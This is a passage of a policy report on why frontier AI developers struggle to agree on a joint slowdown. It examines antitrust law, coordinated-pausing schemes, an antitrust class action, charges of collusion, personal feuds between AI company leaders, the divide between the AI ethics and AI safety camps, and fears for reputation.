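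#### How far a company can commit itself

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, prefers to influence rivals through a "race to the top", which requires no promise from them. When new employees choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

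This could work well for measures that would hurt a company less than losing good engineers. It's less promising for a slowdown, because a company that falls behind may lose engineers as well. Amodei acknowledges that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Thezvi objects that Anthropic thereby draws others into racing towards superintelligence, in return for safety standards that he considers inadequate.

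Investors limit how long a company can hold back. According to UA.News, Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. It announced its delay eleven days later, when it had just taken on many new shareholders. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh the public good against profit, but they do not have to keep any particular pledge, and their successors could drop it. A rival deciding whether to match a year-long slowdown would need to know what Anthropic's board would do nine months in if revenue were falling short of forecasts.

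It is also unclear how much restraint the firms want. Anthropic wrote in June that it would expect to join a verified pause, but in November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Thezvi asks whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, the commitment problem applies only to the slowdown, and better enforcement would not bring about a full pause.

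### Why the law treats a joint pause differently

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that decides alone to delay a model does not violate Section 1, even if the delay hurts its customers, because it has made no agreement. Two companies that independently delay models at the same time do not violate it either. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need more than parallel behaviour to support a claim of conspiracy.

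But companies can make an unlawful agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter proposing restrictions on cheap tickets, and each copy named all eight. The distributors adopted much of the plan. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to one another, because each knew that the plan called for joint action and took part. An AI executive who publicly invites rivals to slow down therefore takes a legal risk, as does a rival who publicly accepts.

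Courts treat a few kinds of agreements between competitors as illegal per se, including price-fixing and simple agreements to restrict output. Once plaintiffs prove that such an agreement exists, the companies cannot defend it by showing that it had benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiffs must show that the agreement harmed competition, the companies can respond by showing that it also benefited competition, and the plaintiffs can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

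Suppose two developers agree to withhold their new models for six weeks while they test them together. If a judge applies the per se rule, proof of the agreement is enough to make the developers liable. Under the rule of reason, they could argue that joint testing gave customers more reliable products and that neither developer could have tested as well alone.

A pause looks like a restriction on output. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that such restrictions are ordinarily illegal per se, but the Court did not apply the per se rule in that case. It used the rule of reason because college football teams need some common rules to have any games to sell, and it still struck down the limits on televised games. AI developers would find this exception hard to use because each can sell its models without its rivals' cooperation.

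Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider the danger. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that judges could not exempt an industry because competition might be dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by test results, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the market. But the engineers also warned of harm to the public, so AI companies would have to persuade a court that the scale of the danger changes the legal question.

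The cost of losing could be large. Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court decides that an illegal six-month slowdown cost them 5 per cent of what they paid. Their loss would be $300 million, which the law would triple to $900 million, and they could collect all of it from any one of the companies. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government does not. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against an agreement even if a court would probably uphold it.

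### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023, coordinated pausing, that would slow developers only when tests revealed a danger. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and develop safeguards.
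5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

In the invented case at the start of this report, Aldine's model might fail a test because it can help people make biological weapons. Corvo would then have to stop work on a similar model that had not failed any test. This makes the scheme safer, since Corvo's model may well have the same capability. But Corvo's customers would also lose a product because of a rival's test result, so the scheme resembles an agreement to restrict output.

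Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in who makes a developer pause. Felstead's analysis suggests that their legal risks differ too:

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Its contract with a shared auditor requires it | Intermediate, because the separate contracts together can work like an agreement between rivals |
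| Pausing agreement | It has promised the other developers | High, because a court may treat the promise as illegal per se |
| Legal requirement | A law requires it | Low, because a firm that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals |

A voluntary pause is lawful but leaves every developer free to continue development. Notifying one another and penalising defectors would make a pause dependable, but a plaintiff would use those same features to prove an agreement. A shared auditor lowers the legal risk somewhat, since each developer makes its promise to the auditor rather than to its rivals, but plaintiffs could still argue that the developers signed because they knew their rivals were signing too. Only a legal requirement is both dependable and safe under competition law, and the developers cannot create one themselves.

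### The class action

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable.

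The plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July statement, but argue that most of it took place on 12 September, when Amodei made his proposal and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed. They argue that rivals are not allowed to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

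*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs, because Amodei issued an invitation and three rivals responded within a day. But a rival can agree with an essay without agreeing to carry out its plan. Altman's only specific promise in his reply was to admit evaluators, which doesn't restrict output, and Musk did not even expect research to slow. The plaintiffs will probably need evidence that the companies made a further commitment in private, and will also have to show that subscribers lost something.

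The announcements of 30 November could give them a new argument, since two of the defendants described delays on the same day. That is still parallel behaviour, and each company gave its own reasons. But when firms respond to each other in public, matching their delays more closely lets each rely more on the other and also makes the delays look more like the result of a deal.

By late September, no judge had approved the proposed class or decided whether the complaint was strong enough to proceed, and the four companies had not responded publicly. The lawsuit may deter cooperation even if it fails, because it came so soon after a few public statements of support.

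### Changing the law

Government agencies could act fastest by issuing guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, saying that the guidelines no longer reflected the law. They have since opened a public inquiry into the subject. Felstead suggests that new guidelines should explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. A group of developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Neither step would fully protect developers, because private plaintiffs could still sue and a court could disagree with the agencies.

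A safe harbour would offer firms more protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts already judge some joint research by the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual loss. That limit would reduce the companies' maximum liability in the earlier example from $900 million to $300 million. However, the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress extend it to temporary restrictions linked to a specific danger, under a transparent process that others could review.

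Congress has previously created a full exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a similar one for AI, covering information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. By mid-September, lawmakers had reportedly added it to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The exemption would let companies warn one another of a danger but would not cover an agreement to stop in response.

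In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. In November, he asked for a much broader law that would require companies to assess risks before training or using a new frontier model internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would run tests, and regulators could block models whose safeguards were too weak for their capabilities. Such a law would remove the commitment problem among American companies, because each would know the others faced the same penalties. It would not bind Chinese developers, so its supporters would still depend on American export controls or talks between the two governments.

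A law also has to be hard to evade. Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept its own separate policy. Mandatory tests by outsiders would be harder to game than companies' reports on themselves, if the tests keep up with the models.

### The charge of collusion

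Critics have good reason to be suspicious of a joint slowdown, because it could be profitable even if there were no danger. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year from their current models and plan to spend $4 billion on new ones, mainly to stop customers from switching to the other. If both delay the new models for a year, each keeps its customers and saves $4 billion that year, while customers wait longer for a better product. A developer that cares only about money could therefore propose the same agreement as one that cares about safety.

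A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for one when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worry that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

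The cost of complying could keep smaller companies out. If hosting evaluators and passing audits cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would face further difficulties because they cannot keep a model's weights secret after publishing them, or withdraw the model if a later test reveals a danger. A safety standard written by companies that sell access to closed models might therefore prevent their competitors from releasing open models at all. Amodei also wants tougher measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers can use distillation to take a competitor's work without permission, but it is also one of the cheaper ways to catch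 up.

The most basic objection is that private companies would decide how much risk the public should bear. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, thinks AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" determine its safety rules. Karpf also agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. Voters cannot remove the executives who write the rules, and those executives can relax the rules when they become expensive, as Anthropic did in February.

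#### What the companies can answer

Amodei accepts much of this last objection. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules. Someone who only wanted to protect a cartel would be unlikely to ask for this, although a market leader can also benefit from rules that its lawyers can handle more easily than a newcomer's can. He supports pursuing voluntary standards alongside legislation because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly.

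Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends on which firms it binds. If only the leaders slow down, their smaller rivals get time to catch up. A rule that applied only to highly capable models would also spare most newcomers, but it could hold back the few that were close to overtaking the leaders. The government could reduce this unfairness by paying for safety tests and letting any company resume as soon as it passed them, conditions that a cartel would have no reason to want. Developers would still compete, partly to be first to make a powerful model safe.

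The objection about open models has a partial answer too. Nobody can withdraw an open model after release, so if tests showed that one could help someone cause mass deaths, there would be a strong reason to delay releasing it. This argument doesn't support restricting weaker open models. Its strength also depends on who designs the tests, which is a reason to have a public body design them rather than the open developers' competitors.

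In response to the legal worries, Altman said that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but did "not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to start giving the public confidence, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

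He and Altman are probably right about the work they had in mind. Each company can hire evaluators, publish test results and delay its own models without any agreement with its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models in 2025, and the talks Lehane described seem to have been about safety, not slowing development. But the shared thresholds that OpenAI called for in November would stop a company from going ahead with a model it wanted to build. If the companies agreed on those thresholds among themselves, they would run the legal risk that Amodei wanted a waiver to remove.

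## Personal and factional conflict

An antitrust waiver would let the heads of rival AI companies negotiate a slowdown, but several of them once worked together, parted on bad terms and have insulted each other since. These quarrels may not be why there is no agreement. People who compete for the same prize often come to dislike each other, and the dislike may not change anything they do.

Personal conflict is between particular people, whereas rivalry comes from the positions they hold and so continues under their successors. The "enmity" in Armstrong's race model covers both.

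### The replacement test

To tell whether personal conflict is blocking an agreement, one can imagine replacing the leaders on both sides with strangers who have the same interests and information. If the strangers would sign, the obstacle was personal.

Suppose a halt is worth 4 to Corvo and 7 to Aldine, the two invented laboratories, and carrying on is worth 2 to each. A director of Corvo with no grudge against Aldine would compare 4 with 2 and agree to the halt. Corvo's actual director dislikes Aldine's director so much that she subtracts 0.7 times his gain from her own. To her, the halt is worth 4 − 4.9 = −0.9 and carrying on is worth 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, so she refuses. A government worried about relative gains would make the same calculation. Replacing Corvo's director would remove the grudge, but the government's next leader would still worry, because a stronger neighbour is dangerous whoever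 holds office.

Distrust is harder to classify than dislike. If Aldine's director has broken two promises, someone at Corvo who knew about them but had never met him would hesitate too. It therefore helps to imagine replacing one leader at a time. If Corvo would sign under a new director of its own, the old director's resentment was the obstacle. If Corvo would sign only after Aldine changed its director, the obstacle was the Aldine director's record, and Corvo's caution may have been reasonable.

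Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) came close to an experiment in replacing national leaders by examining 57 who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Economic growth often changed afterwards, especially in autocracies, so individual leaders do make a difference. But a new leader brings both new policies and new relationships, and the study cannot separate their effects.

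Leaders help create the interests they later defend. Anthropic competes with OpenAI because a group of OpenAI employees fell out with their managers and left to start their own company. A new leader with no part in that dispute would still inherit a commercial rivalry that began partly for personal reasons. Evidence about motives is poor, because people who resent a colleague tend to present their objections as principled, and journalists have reason to exaggerate the personal side of a dispute.

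### Paying to harm others

Laboratory experiments provide cleaner evidence that people will give up money to hurt someone who has offended them. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. The other accepts or rejects the split, and if they reject it, both get nothing. Players reject offers of less than a fifth of the sum about half the time, even though accepting any positive offer would leave them with more money. Someone who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to take $8 away from the proposer.

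Sally Blount ran something like the replacement test on this game in 1995. Players accepted considerably less when she told them that a random device had chosen the split than when the split came from a person who profited from it. The money was the same in both cases, so the players must have been reacting to the proposer.

People act out of spite less often when they have more to lose. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) had Indian villagers play the ultimatum game for sums of up to 20,000 rupees, equal to many months' wages, and hardly anyone rejected even a low offer at the highest stakes. Leaders deciding about a catastrophe may have less to lose from spite than the villagers did. The stakes seem higher, but any single refusal may change the odds of disaster only slightly, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

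Resentment can also turn people against those who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a game in groups of four for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Players ended the round with 20 tokens each if all four kept everything and 32 each if all four gave everything, but a lone free rider ended with 44 if the other three gave everything.

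In one version, players could then punish one another. Each point of punishment cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Five points would cut the lone free rider's 44 tokens to 29, less than the 32 from contributing, so punishment could make cooperation the better choice. In Boston and Melbourne, punishment worked as intended. In other cities, players also punished people who had given as much as they had, or more, and cooperation hardly improved.

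| City | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Across the 16 cities, players contributed less where they punished cooperators more often (a rank correlation of −0.90). In five cities, the option to punish made no statistically significant difference to contributions.

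Revenge is a likely motive for punishing cooperators. Players who had been punished in one round tended to spend more on punishing cooperators in the next, and the effect was strong in seven cities. The game did not reveal who had punished whom, so players seeking revenge had to target the people most likely to have punished them. Herrmann and colleagues mention other possible motives, including a taste for dominance and irritation with do-gooders who make others look bad. Punishment of cooperators was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against cheating the public, although a comparison of 16 student groups cannot show that these conditions caused it.

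An agreement that depends on its members to punish one another could therefore start a feud. A regulator or court is safer, because a company that pays a fine has less reason to retaliate against its rivals. The experiment is weaker evidence of how strong a grudge can become, because the students were strangers who interacted through computers for only an hour or so.

### Leaders who meet

Friendship between leaders might produce agreements that hostility could prevent. Nicholas Wheeler argues in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that leaders who form a bond can come to trust each other's intentions, and then interpret ambiguous moves more charitably. Marcus Holmes argues in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) that people judge intentions better from expressions and tone of voice than from written messages. He draws on brain research, some of it contested, about how people simulate one another's actions.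 If Wheeler and Holmes are right, meetings should help most in a security dilemma, where both sides want peace but neither can tell that the other does.

Their best example is the relationship between Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983. He and Gorbachev met in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986, and in 1987 they signed a treaty that eliminated their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

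Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000–01) that Soviet interests had already shifted. The economy had stagnated, and the country was spending money it did not have on its army and allies. Almost any Soviet leader would have felt pressure to cut back, whatever he thought of Reagan.

The order of events partly supports those who doubt that the friendship between Reagan and Gorbachev explains their countries' arms deals. At Reykjavik the two men came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed over American plans for missile defence. The breakthrough came in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped making limits on those plans a condition for a deal on missiles. George H. W. Bush succeeded Reagan in 1989, spent months reviewing policy, and signed a larger arms treaty with Gorbachev in 1991.

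The Soviet Union also changed leaders, and there the change mattered. The economy was already in trouble under Konstantin Chernenko, who died in March 1985, but he had not made the concessions that Gorbachev later made. This suggests that Gorbachev's ideas about what his country needed were important. His trust in Reagan may have made the concessions feel safer and led him to make them sooner, but it is hard to show that they depended on that trust.

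Meetings can also give leaders false confidence in each other. Neville Chamberlain left his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that he could rely on Hitler's word. Trust between two leaders is of limited use if one of them cannot control his generals. In February 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan held a warm summit in Lahore, but within months their armies were fighting at Kargil, where Pakistani troops had crossed the line dividing Kashmir.

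### The split at OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. The usual explanation is that OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* reports some evidence for this but also describes personal slights and power struggles. DT Next's *For OpenAI's Altman, Anthropic's Amodei competition getting deeply personal* attributes the departure to Amodei's belief that Sam Altman was commercialising the technology too quickly. Explaining his departure in a Bloomberg interview, Amodei asked why anyone would argue with a person whose vision they did not share and whom they did not trust, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*. Altman has said that his "vibes" do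 not fit much traditional AI-safety work, The Decoder reports.

Two longer investigations describe the quarrels behind these statements. A Wall Street Journal report, carried by To Vima, relies largely on unnamed employees, former employees and people close to the leaders. For an article in *The Atlantic*, the journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal messages. 龙 summarises Roose's article in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

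One early dispute at OpenAI was about cooperation. In 2017 an adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that the company could help coordinate AI companies and eventually governments. According to To Vima, Greg Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling artificial general intelligence to governments, including those of Russia and China. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason. That December he wrote to Brockman and others that it would intensify an arms race, 龙 reports. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling the technology to any country.

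Later disputes were more personal. Amodei and his sister Daniela, who co-led OpenAI's language-model project, refused to let Brockman work on it. Amodei was also angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. He then told those two that they could fire him if he did a bad job, and Amodei found out.

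| Dispute | Evidence | How a stranger in Amodei's position might have reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Selling AGI to governments | Unnamed sources and an email; OpenAI denies considering a sale | The same way, if he shared Amodei's views about the danger |
| Altman's promises | Mostly unnamed sources | With similar caution, if he believed the same account |
| Brockman and the language models | Mostly unnamed sources | Perhaps by finding Brockman a role |
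| Credit and the Obama meeting | Mostly unnamed sources | With less anger, though strangers want credit too |

The first two disputes would probably have continued even with different people on Amodei's side. However, the account of Altman's promises comes mainly from people who took sides, and Altman might remember the promises differently. Another dispute concerned OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. The most likely way to keep that promise was a takeover of OpenAI, and Amodei did not want Microsoft, which was about to invest $1 billion, to be able to veto one. According to 龙, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft would not accept this condition, and the episode was one of those that reduced Amodei's trust.

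By the end, Amodei would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and he said he could not work with Brockman. The departing group codenamed the exit talks "The Divorce". The two sides discussed whether they could speak ill of each other in public, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026).

### A feud between companies

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and came close to replacing him. Directors spoke briefly with Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic under his leadership. The news infuriated many OpenAI employees, according to three unnamed people cited in a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah. Altman was back within days. By then the hostility between the leaders had spread to the staff, so even an outsider replacing Altman would have had to overcome it.

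The same report traces the hurried release of ChatGPT to the rivalry. According to four unnamed people, Altman heard in November 2022 that Anthropic was building a chatbot and ordered staff to release one as fast as possible. They did so in two weeks, although OpenAI had considered waiting until March. Any company with a nearly finished product might have done the same on hearing about a competitor, so the episode is better evidence of commercial competition than of personal hostility.

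In February 2026 the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the technology leaders at a summit in New Delhi to join hands for a photograph. Altman and Amodei, who were standing side by side, refused. To Vima says they touched elbows instead, while Murgia, in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, says they raised their fists. The gesture is good evidence that the two men disliked each other, but it doesn't show that their dislike had prevented anything.

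A dispute with the Pentagon later that month had more serious consequences. Amodei refused to let the US military use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government stopped doing business with the company. Altman expressed support for Anthropic's position but also signed his own contract with the Pentagon, which he said protected similar limits. In a message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's claims mendacious. He apologised for the tone after the message leaked, according to a Wall Street Journal column in Mint. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, feared the companies would now be less likely to stand together against government interference.

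Ball's fear was reasonable, but the quarrel probably did not cause the breach. Murgia reports that Google also signed with the Pentagon, and its leaders had no comparable history with Amodei, so the contract itself is a simpler explanation than a grudge. Goldman (2026) instead concluded from the dispute that too few people hold power over the future of AI. That concentration makes personal conflict more dangerous, even if it seldom decides the outcome, because no agreement is possible without the two or three people who matter.

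Elon Musk's quarrel with OpenAI is harder to classify. He co-founded the organisation, left in 2018 and sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI accused him of trying to harm a competitor, since he had started his own AI company. The case was heading for a federal courtroom in Oakland when Drew reported on it in *Elon Musk's Legal War With OpenAI's Sam Altman Set for Showdown*. His motive is unclear because another large donor could have made the same complaint, and any competitor would have gained from the disruption. A ruling for or against Musk cannot show whether his personal history with Altman and Brockman led him to sue.

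### Agreement between men who dislike each other

In September 2026, Altman and Musk both publicly supported Amodei's call to slow the pace of AI development. That same month, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing over credit for a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluid flow. Murgia reports that a New York mathematician and a collaborator at Anthropic had been close to a solution when OpenAI announced one, after spending millions of dollars and using about 10,000 AI agents.

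The endorsements count against the idea that personal conflict was the main obstacle to cooperation, because there is little sign that the men had reconciled. Roose, citing several unnamed people, reports that Altman and Amodei still despise each other, though he gathered his material over several years and some of it may predate the endorsements. The men could apparently agree anyway once recent incidents had made the danger look closer.

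On the other hand, a public endorsement requires very little trust. Nobody had to concede anything to a rival or negotiate with him in private, and both Altman and Amodei said they would keep training new models. Hostility could matter much more when they have to settle who stops first. An unnamed former Anthropic researcher told Murgia that companies keep pushing ahead for reasons that include hubris and "fear that the next guy will do it even worse". That fear can block an agreement even without personal grudges, but years of distrust between the people involved would make it stronger.

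Outside evaluators, tests of each other's models and talks between staff let the companies cooperate without either relying on the word of the other's chief executive. Similarly, the deputies in the invented case could settle terms that their directors could not. Neither company had to fall behind to do this work. Since the companies could cooperate on safety despite the feud but still made no joint promise about pace, commercial and legal obstacles probably matter more than the feud does.

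### Present harms and extreme risks

Conflict between groups can outlast any of their leaders, so the replacement test needs adapting. One version keeps a proposal the same and changes who appears to have made it. Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues did this in the 1980s with a plan for deep nuclear cuts. Among Americans told that the plan came from Reagan, 90 per cent thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed, compared with 44 per cent of those told it came from Gorbachev. Some suspicion of an adversary's offer is sensible, because he presumably expects to gain from it, but both groups were judging identical terms.

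A similar suspicion divides researchers who worry about AI. One group, usually called AI ethics, studies present harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and exploited labour. The other, usually called AI safety, studies extreme risks, including the loss of human control. Both want tighter limits on AI companies, but they often refuse to support each other.

The pause letter of 2023 made the dispute public. It cited a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the dangers of large language models. The four replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the people whom companies were already harming. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media, but said that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. Gebru and Émile Torres later argued that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence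 grew out of ideologies with roots in eugenics, an accusation that makes compromise difficult.

Safety researchers often reply that society can deal with both kinds of problem, though some also rank one above the other. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, told CNN in May 2023 that the concerns of Gebru and other critics were less existentially serious than machines taking over. Gebru had lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over the paper that the letter cited. Whatever Hinton intended, her supporters could hear his remark as another dismissal by a powerful colleague.

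Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the divide in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), using 6,442 papers from twelve computing conferences. More than 80 per cent of collaborations took place within a single camp, and about 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the links between the camps. If researchers chose partners at random, about half of all collaborations would stay within one camp if the camps were equal in size, and 58 per cent would if the split were 70–30. Hostility need not explain the difference, because researchers usually write with others who use the same methods.

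Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In survey experiments with about 10,800 people, reading about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This weakens one of the ethics camp's main arguments with respect to the public. It does not show that funders and legislators, who have limited money and time, can attend to both as easily.

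The camps compete for money and attention, and they disagree about which dangers are real. Strangers with the same differences in belief would still argue over priorities. The conflict is factional when a camp refuses to back a measure, even though both camps want it, because of who proposed it. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that researchers could agree on specific policies without agreeing on the reasons for them. For example, someone who fears biased hiring software and someone who fears a loss of control over AI can both want independent auditors to have access to a company's models.

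Researchers who disagree about which AI dangers matter most have sometimes worked together. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, covered bias and privacy as well as loss of control. Its senior advisers included both Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts many predictions of AI catastrophe. Governments had commissioned the report to describe the evidence without recommending policies, so the contributors could take part without agreeing on which danger should come first.

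## Fear for one's reputation

People who have no quarrel with each other may still refuse to cooperate because they worry about how it would look to others. A president may turn down a trade he privately thinks is fair, and a scientist may leave her worst fear out of a report. Concern for reputation is the obstacle if they would decide differently in a private meeting or a secret ballot.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy was willing to take American missiles out of Turkey if the Soviet Union took its own out of Cuba, but he did not want allies or voters to see him make the trade under threat. His brother Robert made the promise to the Soviet ambassador in private and insisted on secrecy. The United States removed the missiles the following April. The secrecy made the concession possible, but it also misled many people into believing for years that American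 firmness alone had ended the crisis.

### Four reputations and their audiences

| Reputation for | Main audience | What a party avoids in order to protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping promises | Possible partners, such as allies and lenders | Breaking an agreement |
| Resolve | Rivals who might make further demands | Making a concession |
| Sound judgement | Colleagues, funders and the press | Warning of a danger that may never appear |
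| Good motives | The public, customers and regulators | Proposing a safety measure that would also bring it profit |

A party that wants to be known for keeping its promises has to do what it agreed to do, which helps cooperation. But wanting to look resolute, sensible or disinterested can stop a party from making an agreement at all.

These audiences can want opposite things. Suppose Corvo, one of the two hypothetical laboratories, promises to pause and keeps its word. Aldine, the other laboratory, may trust it more, but Corvo's investors may think it weak, some scientists may think its staff alarmist, and a regulator may suspect it of trying to hold back smaller firms.

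### Do rivals remember who backed down?

Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a state's commitments depend on one another, so if it backs down in one place, others will doubt its threats elsewhere. President Truman similarly justified fighting in Korea by arguing that doing nothing would encourage further attacks in other places.

A government may refuse even a small concession if it expects the concession to encourage further demands. Suppose an arms agreement would bring it a gain of 3 units but require a concession that means a loss of 1, for a net gain of 2. If the government expects the concession to encourage three more demands, each with a further loss of 1, it expects a net loss of 1 and refuses.

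Jonathan Mercer concluded in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He drew on the psychological finding that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. When an enemy retreats, its rival is pleased, assumes that the enemy had little choice, and so does not expect another retreat. Mercer's evidence came from crises among the European powers before the First World War.

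Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) by studying what leaders and their advisers said during crises. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines over West Berlin between 1958 and 1961 and let them pass, yet American and British officials kept taking his threats seriously. They paid more attention to Soviet military power and what was at stake than to the missed deadlines.

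In a 2015 study, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo statistically analysed records of 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001, including threats that never led to fighting. They treated a country as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and assumed that the effect on its reputation faded over ten years.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than twice as high |
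| The same, leaving out challenges from the rival it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, for new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory for ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

Replacing the leader who had backed down made no clear difference, so the reputation seems to belong at least partly to the country.

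Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think Press looked for the effects of reputation at the wrong time. Before the Falklands War of 1982, the Argentine foreign minister concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would not fight for a colony. By the time the crisis began, that conclusion was already part of Argentine officials' beliefs about British interests, so they had no reason to mention Suez again. The case also shows that such lessons can be wrong, since Britain sent a fleet and won.

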